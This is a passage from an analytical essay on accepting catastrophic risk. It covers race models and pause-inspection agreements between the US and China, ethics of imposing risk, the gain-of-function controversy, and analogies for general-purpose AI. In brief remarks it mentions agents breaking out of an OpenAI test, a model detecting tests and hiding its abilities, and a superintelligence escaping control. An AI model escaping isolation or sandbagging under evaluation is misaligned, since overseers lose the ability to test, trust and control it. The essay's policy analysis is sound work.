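Tan calls this range the "suicide region". Suppose the AI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, winning is worth 100, deploying costs 10, and each country loses 1,000 in a catastrophe. Deploying first is worth 80 − 200 − 10, or −130, and coming second is worth −200. Each country would rather deploy, although both would be better off if neither did. If each country would lose 10,000 instead, the values become −1,930 and −2,000. Deploying first is still better by 70, and the region's upper limit rises from a prize of 262.5 to 2,512.5. In this model, a more severe catastrophe doesn't deter either country, and it widens the range of prizes for which they race at a loss.

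A nuclear standoff is different, because a country that holds its fire may avoid the war altogether. The more destructive the war would be, the stronger the country's reason to wait.

Tan's result depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the first country waits. If the rival would deploy only with probability q, waiting has an expected loss of 200q, compared with 130 for deploying, so deploying is better only if q is above 65 percent. If the loss from a catastrophe is 10,000, q has to be above 96.5 percent. The danger no longer cancels out of the comparison, and a larger danger makes waiting more attractive. Tan acknowledges that in a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, where countries choose whether to race at all, mutual restraint can be stable if the danger is large enough. Tan replies that the AI race has already begun, so each side should expect the other to continue. That is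 the race argument's fourth premise, and Tan's model assumes it without providing evidence for it.

The model also assumes that the rival's AI would be equally dangerous. If the rival needed another year, and research during that year cut the risk to 10 percent, the expected loss from coming second would be only 100. Waiting would then be better than deploying, even if the rival were certain to go ahead.

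If the rival were less careful, the result would reverse. With a 30 percent chance of catastrophe from the rival's AI, coming second would mean an expected loss of 300, and the advantage of deploying first would grow from 70 to 170. A country would then prefer to deploy first even if winning were worth nothing. Tan calls the extra 100 a "saviour premium" and cites the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as people who have justified speed this way. Two rivals can each believe they are the careful one, and those most worried about catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry.

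Sharing the prize would weaken the incentive to race. In the example, if the loser were guaranteed about 49 percent of the winnings, neither country would race at a loss. Tan also considers making developers post a deposit that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate. To remove the suicide region, the deposit would have to be twice one country's loss from the catastrophe, which Tan accepts nobody could pay. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe launches.

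### How far ahead the United States is

Chinese companies are trying to build more capable AI, so the first premise is stronger than it was for the German bomb in 1944. But their efforts don't prove that China's government has a crash programme for superintelligence. Whether the second premise holds depends heavily on how people measure the gap.

Much of the evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that the best Chinese open-weight model on 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that an American model had reached 93 days before that date. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot AI released Kimi's weights a month earlier, and it grew only because no better open model had come out since. The comparison leaves out models that companies keep private, so it can't measure the gap between the best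 systems in each country.

Other measures give a longer lead. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek itself claimed a lag of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

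Even a single model can lead analysts to very different conclusions about how far China trails the United States. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that a US lead of six to 12 months might have collapsed. Two weeks later, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire put China six to eight months behind. Raschka calculates that K3 was 95 days behind at release. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) reports a 2.7 percent performance gap, but a difference in scores does not show how many months the follower needs to catch up.

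### What would happen to the lead in a slowdown

A decision-maker needs to know more than the size of today's lead. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that what matters is how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. Some Chinese progress comes from China's own chips, researchers and data, and some from American technology. One important route is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. McGuire reports that the White House accused Moonshot of using distillation and banned American chips to train K3.

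If American progress slowed, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer new ideas to copy. The AI Futures Project therefore estimates that China, now only four to eight months behind, would take about a year to catch up if the United States stopped completely. It adds that the United States could speed up again if China came close. American companies also can't yet keep foreign governments from stealing their models, so racing ahead might give China the same capabilities soon afterwards. A slower pace would leave time to improve security.

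Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives this argument a mathematical form. The follower does some research itself and also copies a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. Copying therefore slows down as the gap closes. If u is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops, and both countries were previously advancing at the same speed, then:

catch-up time ÷ current lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

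A follower that copies nothing catches up in a time equal to the current lead. If copying provides four times as much progress as its own research, catching up takes about twice as long. The AI Futures Project's estimates imply a similar ratio, and in Gan's full model copying provides 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. Gan derives that figure from an assumed six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time, so it is not separate evidence that China depends on copying. With an eight-month lead and the same catch-up time, the simpler formula gives 58 percent. If the lead were three months, as on Raschka's measure, and copying made up 80 percent of Chinese progress, China would catch up in about six months.

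The leader can also protect its lead without moving faster. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to about 15. Better security against theft and distillation would therefore give the leader more time for safety work, and would be useful whether or not the leader slows down.

### When slowing down alone makes things worse

A developer that slows down when its rival doesn't may hand the lead to somebody less careful. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American companies and policymakers fear losing the lead to China. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that this fear is not absurd. A careful developer that falls behind may also lose influence over how others use the technology.

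Gan's model shows how a rule meant to reduce risk could increase it. In the model, the follower keeps racing and learns about safety at half the leader's usual rate. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. A rule that slows the leader whenever its own monthly risk reaches a ceiling cuts the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75 to 65 percent, ignoring the follower, but raises the total risk from both countries to 97 percent. The rule delays the leader late in development, when both countries are running dangerous systems, and gives the follower time to catch up. Requiring AI researchers to use older models has a similar effect and raises the total to 87 percent.

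Other ways of slowing down work much better, even when only the leader slows down. If the leader pauses for 12 months at the start and spends the time on safety research, the total risk falls to 29 percent, close to the 27 percent if both countries pause for a year. The leader can't pause alone for much longer than 12 months without being overtaken, but a joint two-year pause would cut the risk to 7 percent.

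These results hold only if the first country to finish removes the danger from both programmes, perhaps by using its AI to defend everyone. If the follower still completes its programme after the leader finishes, the risk is 79 percent even with a two-year joint pause. Winning the race or pausing for two years would then do little to protect anyone unless the follower also made its programme safer or stopped it.

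The evidence that Chinese developers are less careful is also limited. The British government's AI Security Institute reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the Institute's cyberattack tasks. Its developer, Moonshot, also cannot recall the weights now that they are public. These are good reasons to worry about misuse, but they don't show that Moonshot is more likely than an American company to lose control of a future system. The incident at OpenAI in July 2026 also makes it hard to assume that an American lead would be safe.

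### How long an agreement could hold

If a country doubts that its rival will slow down, it could propose a joint pause and offer inspections. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that human auditors inside AI laboratories could detect forbidden research and training. If the rival agreed to such inspections, the country would have direct evidence about the fourth premise, though the rival would still be tempted to cheat.

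Gan models that temptation with payoffs in arbitrary units. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if it succeeds, but if inspectors catch it in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. Cheating no longer has a higher expected payoff than pausing once the chance of being caught is at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 percent. If inspectors find cheating at an average rate of m times a month, and cheating takes w months to succeed, the chance of catching it in time is 1 − e^(−mw), so mw must be at least 0.383 to reach that threshold.

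Inspecting at rate m also lowers each country's payoff by 27m. A joint pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept m above about 0.056. At that rate, inspectors need at least 6.9 months to catch a cheat.

At the start of the pause they have 12 months, because that is how long the follower would need to overtake. But each country's stock of computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a secret programme that starts later runs faster. After a year of the pause, it would succeed in 8.6 months, and after two years in 5.7. The time available falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause, and the agreement is then no longer worth its cost. The result changes a great deal with the assumptions:

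| Change to Gan's example | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 months |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 months |
| Inspections cost twice as much | It cannot start |
| A country needs two months to restart after catching a cheat | 10.9 months |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 months |
| The follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 months |
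| The follower has equal computing power but is still six months behind | It cannot start |

The payoffs are illustrative, and the agreement can be weaker than the table suggests. With just enough inspection to make cheating unprofitable, about 68 percent of secret attempts would still succeed. The threat to restart must also be credible. If Gan uses the simulation's 80 percent risk for a race, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than join the race. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4.

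An agreement could last longer if it covered computing power as well as research. In Gan's model, the follower's catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows during the pause. If both countries also stopped adding chips, inspectors would still have the full 12 months.

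## Deciding who may accept the risk on behalf of others

If the governments of the United States and China agreed on how much danger from AI to accept, they would also be deciding for more than six billion people elsewhere, about four-fifths of the world's population. A programme whose benefits far outweigh its risks can still wrong the people it endangers if they never agreed to it, will see little of the benefit or don't know about the danger.

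In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, Sven Ove Hansson (2004) describes a gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only repairman, who will fix the leak but has a 90 percent chance of dying in an explosion, or release the gas over the neighbourhood, where 10,000 people would each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending in the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas means 10. Hansson argues that a rational manager might still refuse to send him, because that would be unfair to him and infringe his rights. If the repairman volunteered, much of this objection would disappear, although the expected deaths would be the same.

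### Conditions for imposing a risk

Hansson starts from a right not to have other people put you in danger, and asks what could override it. He tries five rules, each meant to repair the one before:

1. Somebody's benefit must outweigh the risk. A factory could then make its neighbours ill whenever its customers gained enough.
2. The benefit to the endangered person must outweigh the risk. Strangers' driving endangers you and does nothing for you, so this rule would stop nearly all traffic.
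3. People may also share a risk under an arrangement that benefits each of them. You may endanger me by driving if I may do the same to you. But this doesn't let people trade different risks, as when each of us lives near a factory that makes what the other one buys.
4. The risk must be part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the endangered person's advantage. One class of workers could still face almost all the danger and end up barely better off than they would be outside society.
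5. The system must also be equitable, so that everyone in danger gets a fair share of its advantages.

Hansson proposes the fifth rule only as a preliminary answer, and what it allows depends heavily on what counts as equitable. Under this rule, the people behind a programme need a reason that applies to each person they endanger, not just a total of the benefits. A laboratory in a rich country that studies dangerous viruses would have to explain what people in a poor country gain from its work, since a pandemic would reach them and a vaccine might not.

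The rule works best for risks that are frequent and limited, because someone who loses from one activity can gain from many others. It gives much less support for accepting a risk of human extinction, which would end the whole system and leave nobody to compensate.

Hansson argues that if everyone exposed to a risk had to give permission, you could forbid me to drive through your town, and I could forbid you to heat your house with coal. Since almost everything people do puts somebody at slight risk, the result would be "a society of stalemates". Some philosophers ask instead what people would agree to under fair conditions, but a cautious person and a gambler would accept different risks, and Hansson finds no single rule that everyone would choose.

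Telling people about a risk is much easier than getting everyone's consent. In *Risks, Benefits, and Ethics in Gain-of-Function Studies*, the legal scholar Rebecca Dresser lists notice and consent separately among the things that people exposed to research might be owed. People who know about a danger can object, move away or prepare for it, even if they have no veto.

### When any one group can go ahead

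Giving everyone a veto would stop too many projects, but letting anyone go ahead is dangerous even if they all mean well. Suppose ten groups could each carry out the same project, which would do more harm than good. They study it independently, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65 percent.

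Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, called this problem the unilateralist's curse. If N groups each have an independent probability p of wrongly deciding to proceed, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, much as the bidder who most overestimates the prize often wins an auction. In 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin imported about two dozen rabbits to Australia, reportedly saying that a few could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits and had not, but his misjudgement was enough to start a plague.

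If the ten groups held a majority vote and kept to the result, at least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 1 in 6,800. Groups that can't talk to each other can still allow for the curse by asking why nobody else has gone ahead and by requiring stronger evidence than they would alone. Bostrom and colleagues sum up the attitude they want as "comply in action, defy in thought".

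These figures assume that the groups make mistakes independently. If all ten rely on the same flawed safety report, the chance that somebody proceeds is closer to 10 percent, but voting won't help, because they will all vote the same way.

Deciding who should vote is also hard. A vote among the groups able to carry out the project leaves out those who thought it was a bad idea and so never learned how, which tilts the result towards going ahead. It also leaves out the people who would suffer the consequences. Bostrom and colleagues see the case for including both, but they don't settle the question.

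The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If ten groups must all approve a worthwhile project, and each has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the project has a 65 percent chance of being blocked. This is another reason not to require unanimous consent.

A common objection is that progress often depends on people who defy their peers. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among officials with access to them. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* takes this side. Bostrom and colleagues accept that unilateral action may have done more good than harm in the past, when people deferred too much to authority, but they doubt that scientists today are too deferential. The objection is most convincing when a mistake would be contained. Society can tolerate many mavericks if their experiments can only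 waste money, but not if those experiments can start a pandemic.

### Making influenza spread more easily

By 2011 the H5N1 strain of bird flu had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) wanted to find out whether that could change. Influenza spreads among ferrets much as it does among people, so Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam altered the virus and passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread through the air. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin got a similar result by combining a gene from H5N1 with genes from the 2009 pandemic virus. The ferrets that caught Fouchier's virus through the air survived, so it is unclear how deadly it would have been to humans.

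The public argument began only after the experiments were over, when the scientists and their funder had already accepted the risk of an accident on everyone else's behalf. In December 2011 the US government's biosecurity advisers recommended leaving out the details that would let others repeat the work. They reversed their advice the following March, after the teams revised their papers, and journals published both in full. Influenza researchers also paused such experiments for about a year. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) reports that the experiments made the epidemiologist Lone Simonsen wonder whether scientists were really the good guys they liked to think they were.

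People call such work gain-of-function research, a term that also covers many experiments that aren't dangerous. In 1937, researchers passed the yellow fever virus through chicken cells until it no longer made people ill, which led to a vaccine (Zimmer and Gorman, 2021). Doctors also treat melanoma, a skin cancer, with a herpes virus engineered to attack tumours. According to Undark, the virologist Michael Imperiale estimates that only about a dozen laboratories in the world do the kind of work that causes concern.

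Supporters of the influenza experiments say that knowing which mutations help a virus spread lets health officials watch for them in birds and prepare vaccines earlier. Selgelid (2016), who analysed the ethics of this research for the government's advisers, says it ultimately aims to improve outbreak preparation and medical countermeasures. Critics reply that a mutation may have a different effect in another strain, and that officials sample too few wild viruses to rely on such warnings. These critics include microbiologists and specialists in biosafety and public health, according to The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate*.

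The relevant benefit of a dangerous experiment is what it adds to safer ones. Researchers can learn some of the same things by studying single viral proteins or weakened viruses that cannot spread. If those methods would provide nine tenths of the useful knowledge, only the remaining tenth can justify the extra risk.

### Rival estimates of an accident

The two sides also disagreed enormously about how likely an accident was, although they calculated the risk in broadly the same way. Both multiplied the chance of a laboratory worker becoming infected by the chance of the infection spreading out of control.

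In 2014 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated an infection rate from records of accidents in American high-security laboratories. Fouchier objected that these averages were a poor guide to the risk in his own laboratory, where workers had extra protective equipment, vaccinations and a quarantine plan. He lowered the probabilities to account for each precaution.

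Suppose a laboratory has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of infecting a worker, one in ten such infections starts a pandemic, and a pandemic kills 10 million people. The laboratory then causes 1,000 expected deaths a year. If better precautions make the infection and its spread each a hundred times less likely, expected deaths fall to 0.1 a year.

Fouchier was right that a careful laboratory can be safer than average, but multiplying the effects of several precautions assumes that they fail independently. A worker who ignores a torn glove may also fail to report a fever, so the equipment and the quarantine can fail for the same reason. Lipsitch and Inglesby's historical records include such failures, although they come from laboratories with different equipment and organisms.

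In 2004 workers at a Beijing laboratory caught SARS and infected other people, one of whom died, before officials stopped the outbreak. The escape shows that good facilities don't guarantee containment. Influenza would be harder to stop because people can spread it before they feel ill.

At a National Academies symposium, the risk analyst Charles Haas said that assessors had concentrated on hazards and needed to consider the danger to people living nearby and the rest of the world, as well as to laboratory workers. The choice of inputs is therefore a public matter, because a scientist who picks the lower infection rate is also deciding how much danger strangers will face.

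### From a funding pause to a ban

In October 2014 the US government stopped funding new experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or transmissible in mammals. Accidents at federal laboratories that summer had added to the pressure for a pause. It lasted until December 2017, when the health department began to review such projects before funding them. The department did not name its reviewers or publish their reasons. The public learned only from press reports in 2019 that it had cleared influenza experiments by Fouchier and Kawaoka to resume.

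The US government issued broader rules in 2024. In May 2025, just before they took effect, President Trump ordered a replacement and suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until it was ready. By then many people suspected that COVID-19 had come from a laboratory, though its origin remains disputed.

The replacement policy took more than a year. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) bans federal funding for research that enhances a biological agent in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. The seven include making the agent spread more easily, helping it resist treatment, changing the species it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen. If a project might have one of these results, a new review body must first advise that it falls outside the ban.

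Even Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter control, thinks the policy could be too lenient or too strict in practice, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall believes the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Huxiu reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold and that about half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, so delaying useful research on it could lead to many deaths.

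In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, chief strategy officer of the American Society for Microbiology, also says he would rather spend money on safer facilities and training than risk prohibiting research that could detect or treat disease. This is a strong argument for most infectious disease research, but a weaker one for research on a new virus that spreads easily between people, because no amount of training rules out an escape.

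The policy may also miss some dangerous work. It disregards a harmful result that experts consider possible but "highly unlikely". This is reasonable for a minor crop disease, but a 1 in 1,000 chance of creating a pandemic virus may deserve a review. The ban also does not apply to other governments or to private laboratories that take no federal money. Bostrom and colleagues warn that national rules can move the unilateralist's curse to the level of countries, where the most optimistic government decides.

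### Secrecy and conflicts of interest

Before the first atomic test, a few scientists and officials judged the risk that it would ignite the atmosphere. The public did not hear of the risk until years later. AI Impacts quotes one scientist's complaint that the risk had got into a document in Washington, so officials kept asking about it. He was confident in the physics, but those officials were among the few people outside the laboratory who could ask about the risk.

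The Army had good reason to hide the bomb from its enemies, but it could have moved the families living near the New Mexico test site without telling them why. Instead, it gave them no warning and explained the blast as an accident at an ammunition store. Congress did not extend compensation to people downwind of the test until 2025.

The collider laboratories were much more open, but they chose physicists to review the safety of physics experiments. Brookhaven's director set up a safety committee after alarming press reports, and one of its four members, Wit Busza, led an experiment at the new collider, RHIC. Four of the five physicists who wrote the LHC's 2008 safety review worked at CERN. Both groups published their reasoning, so outsiders such as Kent could find gaps in the safety case for RHIC. Outsiders could not have checked the reasoning behind the atomic test, or behind the influenza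 experiments that the health department cleared in private.

A conflict of interest can arise without money or dishonesty. Hyams (2022), in *Global catastrophic risk and the drivers of scientist attitudes towards policy*, analyses interviews with AI and biotechnology researchers, many of whom placed a high value on pursuing interesting questions for their own sake. Careers also reward people who get results. A researcher with these incentives may choose the more favourable of two plausible assumptions at every step without ever feeling biased. The signs are resolving every uncertainty in the project's favour, or starting a safety review only when journalists ask for one.

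The 2026 pathogen policy addresses some of this by requiring the review body to name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and report each year on its recommendations. But applicants are the first to judge whether their own research is dangerous. Funding agencies check those judgements, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the cases in which applicants judged their research not to be dangerous. If it chose those cases at random, it would on average miss at least three quarters of any mistakes that the agencies had overlooked.

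Independent assessors are hard to find when only a dozen laboratories do the work, because most people who understand it have either done it or compete with those who have. Specialists in accidents and public health can judge much of the case without that experience. Assessors' independence also depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them, and the same is true of evaluators placed inside AI companies.

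Even if people agree on a risk limit in advance, as Kent recommended, scientists can still adjust their estimates of the risk. If Fouchier's inputs put his experiment far below the limit and Lipsitch's put it far above, someone without a stake must choose between the two estimates before the limit can be applied.

Public consultation can reveal harms and objections that specialists have overlooked. NIH held six regional listening sessions on new laboratory safety rules and then published a draft, and its *Request for Comment* (2026) invites responses until 19 October. The rules will replace guidelines that go back to Asilomar, where the biologists invited twelve journalists, possibly to avoid accusations of a cover-up. Consultation can't show whether a virus will escape, so it can't replace expert assessment. It also can't replace Hansson's condition of fairness, because a majority may be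 willing to endanger a minority.

An American consultation also leaves out most of the people a pandemic could kill. Some astronomers face the same difficulty in deciding whether to send radio messages to possible alien civilisations, because critics fear the messages could attract hostile ones. According to AI Impacts, a committee of the International Academy of Astronautics drafted a principle in 2007 that a body broadly representative of humankind should make that decision. The principle was never adopted, and enthusiasts went on sending messages.

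## Testing whether a comparison carries over to general-purpose AI

Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so people argue about its dangers by comparing it with something else. Supporters of building it talk about surgery and the Moon landings, and opponents talk about Russian roulette. Both sides use the atomic bomb. Six questions help to find where a comparison breaks down:

1. Do people understand how the disaster would happen?
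2. Would the worst failure stay contained?
3. Does the danger come once, or does it continue?
4. Can anyone show that the technology is safe before committing to it?
5. Would the people at risk receive the benefit?
6. Does one person or organisation control the outcome?

| Case | Mechanism understood | Worst case contained | Exposure | Safety shown first | Benefit to those at risk | One actor in control |
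|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart surgery | Yes | Limited to the patient | Once | Odds known from earlier patients | Yes | Yes |
| Russian roulette | Yes | Limited to the player | Once per turn | No | No | Yes |
| First atomic test (igniting the air) | Yes | No | Once | Yes, by calculation | Some | Yes |
| Particle collider | Mostly | No | Years | Mostly | Little | Yes |
| Uncrewed rocket test | Yes | Nearly, over empty sea | Once per flight | Partly | Little | Yes |
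| Crewed Moon flight | Mostly | Limited to the crew | Once per flight | Partly, in stages | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered influenza | Partly | No | Continuing | No | Uneven | No |
| Most capable general-purpose AI | No | No | Continuing | No | Uncertain | No |

These answers are judgements, and the last row applies only to the most capable systems. Developers train these systems instead of designing them part by part, so they often can't explain a system's behaviour. Isolation can fail, as it did when agents broke out of OpenAI's test in July 2026.

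General-purpose AI is especially hard to test. Häggström points out that no finite number of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and that people keep discovering new abilities in leading models months after their release. Unlike a rocket seal, a model could also detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do, so testers would have to trust the model before they could trust the results.

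A comparison can fail on most of these questions and still be useful, because it only has to hold for the features its conclusion relies on. Rocket engineers learn by losing prototypes, but this supports AI developers doing the same only if their failures are also contained. Rocket engineers also have outsiders check their work because builders tend to be too optimistic, and that reason applies to AI developers whether or not their failures are contained.

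### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. Whether to operate depends on how much risk the patient will tolerate, how much better life would be afterwards, and whether a more skilful surgeon might become available. He uses this comparison to correct writers who had likened AI development to Russian roulette. A roulette player is healthy and gains nothing by surviving, whereas everyone alive today will eventually die. The correction is fair because the roulette comparison leaves out the benefit that has to be weighed against the risk.

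One of those writers was the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In a 2023 article in *Nautilus*, he and Tam Hunt argued that even a safer kind of AI would amount to roulette "with a live round in almost every chamber". If that means five rounds in six chambers, the chance of death is 83 percent. Under Bostrom's simplest rule, launching is worthwhile at any risk below 97 percent, so it would still be worthwhile here, because people would live another 233 years on average instead of 40. The two sides must therefore disagree about more than the probability of catastrophe.

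Hunt and Yampolskiy believe that nobody can solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence, because people would have to explain and predict its choices, and only people as intelligent as it is could do that. If they are right, delaying development until someone solves the problem is pointless, unlike delaying an operation until a better surgeon is available. But a beginner at chess who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict that the grandmaster will win. Developers might likewise be confident about what a system is trying to do without foreseeing how it will do it, although nobody has shown how to gain that confidence.

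Yampolskiy makes a better objection in an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026). He says controlling superintelligence would take "a perpetual safety machine", one that never fails, however advanced the AI becomes and whoever attacks it. Surgery puts a patient at risk for a limited time, but a superintelligence would put people at risk for as long as it ran.

That difference could undo most of the benefit. Bostrom's figure of 1,400 years comes from a yearly death rate of 0.07 percent. If a superintelligence also had a 1 percent chance each year of escaping control and killing everyone, life expectancy would fall to 1/(0.0007 + 0.01), or about 93 years. If the yearly chance were above 2.4 percent, people would on average live less than the 40 years they can expect now, even if the launch were safe. The surgery comparison therefore works only if the danger fades after the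 launch, which might happen if the AI helped people make it safer.

A heart patient can also ask how earlier patients fared, but humanity has no such record for general-purpose AI and would have to rely on tests of the system itself. Bostrom models a test in which a system's chance of failing equals its chance of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 10 percent risk would have a 59 percent chance of passing five such tests, and one with a 20 percent risk would have a 33 percent chance, so five passes would barely help testers tell the two apart. Bostrom says such tests are better at separating "clearly terrible" systems from "not obviously terrible" ones.

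The other main disagreement is about consent. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who says governments are failing in their duty when they let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". His objection is about who is taking the risk and with whose lives. It would hold even if humanity were ill and the operation were worth having, just as a surgeon who operates on a conscious patient without asking does wrong even if the patient recovers.

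Two people with the same heart disease can choose different dates for surgery. The launch of a superintelligence would affect old and young people at the same time, so whoever chose the date would overrule those who wanted a different one.

Häggström objects that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom has replied in discussion that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform the decision, whoever ought to make it. This is reasonable, since doctors explain the odds before a patient consents. But the people best placed to act on Bostrom's figures run AI companies, and in his comparison they correspond to the surgeons rather than to the patient, whose consent is needed.

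The AI developers in the surgeon's role are also competing with one another, and a heart patient would be right to worry about a surgeon who operated today for fear that a colleague would do it tomorrow. Russell believes that the head of every leading AI company would like to "disarm", but that anyone who did so alone would lose ground to competitors and be fired by investors. Bostrom also writes that nobody has full control over the timing.

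Häggström's own comparison is a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. He notes that the driver at least asks the passengers first. The comparison fits a danger that people share, but Häggström acknowledges that AI could do far more good than saving five minutes, such as curing disease. Surgery is a better comparison for considering whether any benefit could justify the risk, but it doesn't justify a company taking that risk for everyone else.

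### The first atomic test

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the AI race to the Manhattan Project in an added comment. Zhao wrote that the atomic scientists had thought their test might ignite the oxygen in the atmosphere but went ahead anyway. Zhao feared that competition with China would lead people to take similar risks with AI.

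A critic replied that the scientists had not gambled, because their calculations had ruled out the danger. The critic added that the worry was about nitrogen, not oxygen. The physics is sound, but the critic relies mostly on a Los Alamos report that the physicists wrote in 1946, a year after the test.

Häggström uses the same report to argue the opposite. He quotes its closing call for further work as a doubt that the project's leaders overlooked when they went ahead in July 1945. But that sentence was written later, so they can't have overlooked it, although the scientists may well have had similar doubts at the time.

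Zhao's main fear, that a race makes people careless, doesn't depend on the story about the atmosphere. Castle Bravo, in 1954, is a better example of it than the 1945 test. The United States was by then in an arms race with the Soviet Union, and it exploded a bomb whose power its designers had badly misjudged. In 1945, the scientists had investigated the danger and no rival was close to a bomb.

Correcting the history makes the comparison more worrying for AI, because the physicists understood the reaction they feared well enough to rule it out. Häggström compares their report with OpenAI's 2023 report on its model GPT-4. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources on its own, and said that further research was needed. It then released the model, which caused no such disaster. But while the physicists could explain why the reaction would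 die out, the testers had only seen GPT-4 fail at certain tasks, which is little evidence that its successor will fail too.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* that releasing slightly stronger AI systems one after another doesn't show that still stronger ones will be safe, unless the developers have a theory they can test on the weaker systems. He compares this to testing a bomb that people fear might ignite the atmosphere. Exploding a bomb a tenth as powerful, and then one a fifth as powerful, would not show that the full-sized bomb was safe.

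Axios quotes another OpenAI employee, Leo Gao, comparing a coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". Whether a chain reaction runs away depends on k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. In AI research, k might be the size of each round of improvement compared with the one before. If k is 0.5, all the later rounds together add no more than the first, but if k is 1.1, the fiftieth round is more than 100 times as large as the first. Physicists measured k for uranium before anyone built a bomb. Nobody has a comparable measurement for AI research, so the comparison explains how a runaway could happen but not how likely one is.

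### What the bomb comparison captures and misses

Politicians and AI executives have also used the bomb as a guide to regulating AI, for example by proposing an international agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an analysis for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, see one useful similarity. A bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and an advanced AI model requires large numbers of specialised chips. Both are physical things that governments can count and restrict. The United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's computing power for AI.

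Critics of the comparison between nuclear technology and AI think the differences matter more than the similarities. A country can run a nuclear power station without ever making bomb-grade material, so inspectors can tell peaceful work from military work. AI's peaceful and harmful uses can't be separated this way, because a system that helps chemists design medicines might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Reactors and centrifuges are hard to move in secret, whereas anyone can copy a released AI model, and removing its safeguards is cheap. Private companies also dominate AI development. In 2023 they built 51 notable models, while governments built two.

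Klyman and Piliero therefore recommend rules about behaviour. They cite an agreement under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave each other notice of dangerous manoeuvres at sea, and suggest that countries could give similar notice before large training runs. They also want companies to assess the risks of a new model in secure facilities, as biologists do with dangerous pathogens.

Doubts about controlling the technology are most convincing for models that people can already download. The most capable new systems still need enormous numbers of chips, so governments can borrow more from nuclear controls before a model is built than after it is released.

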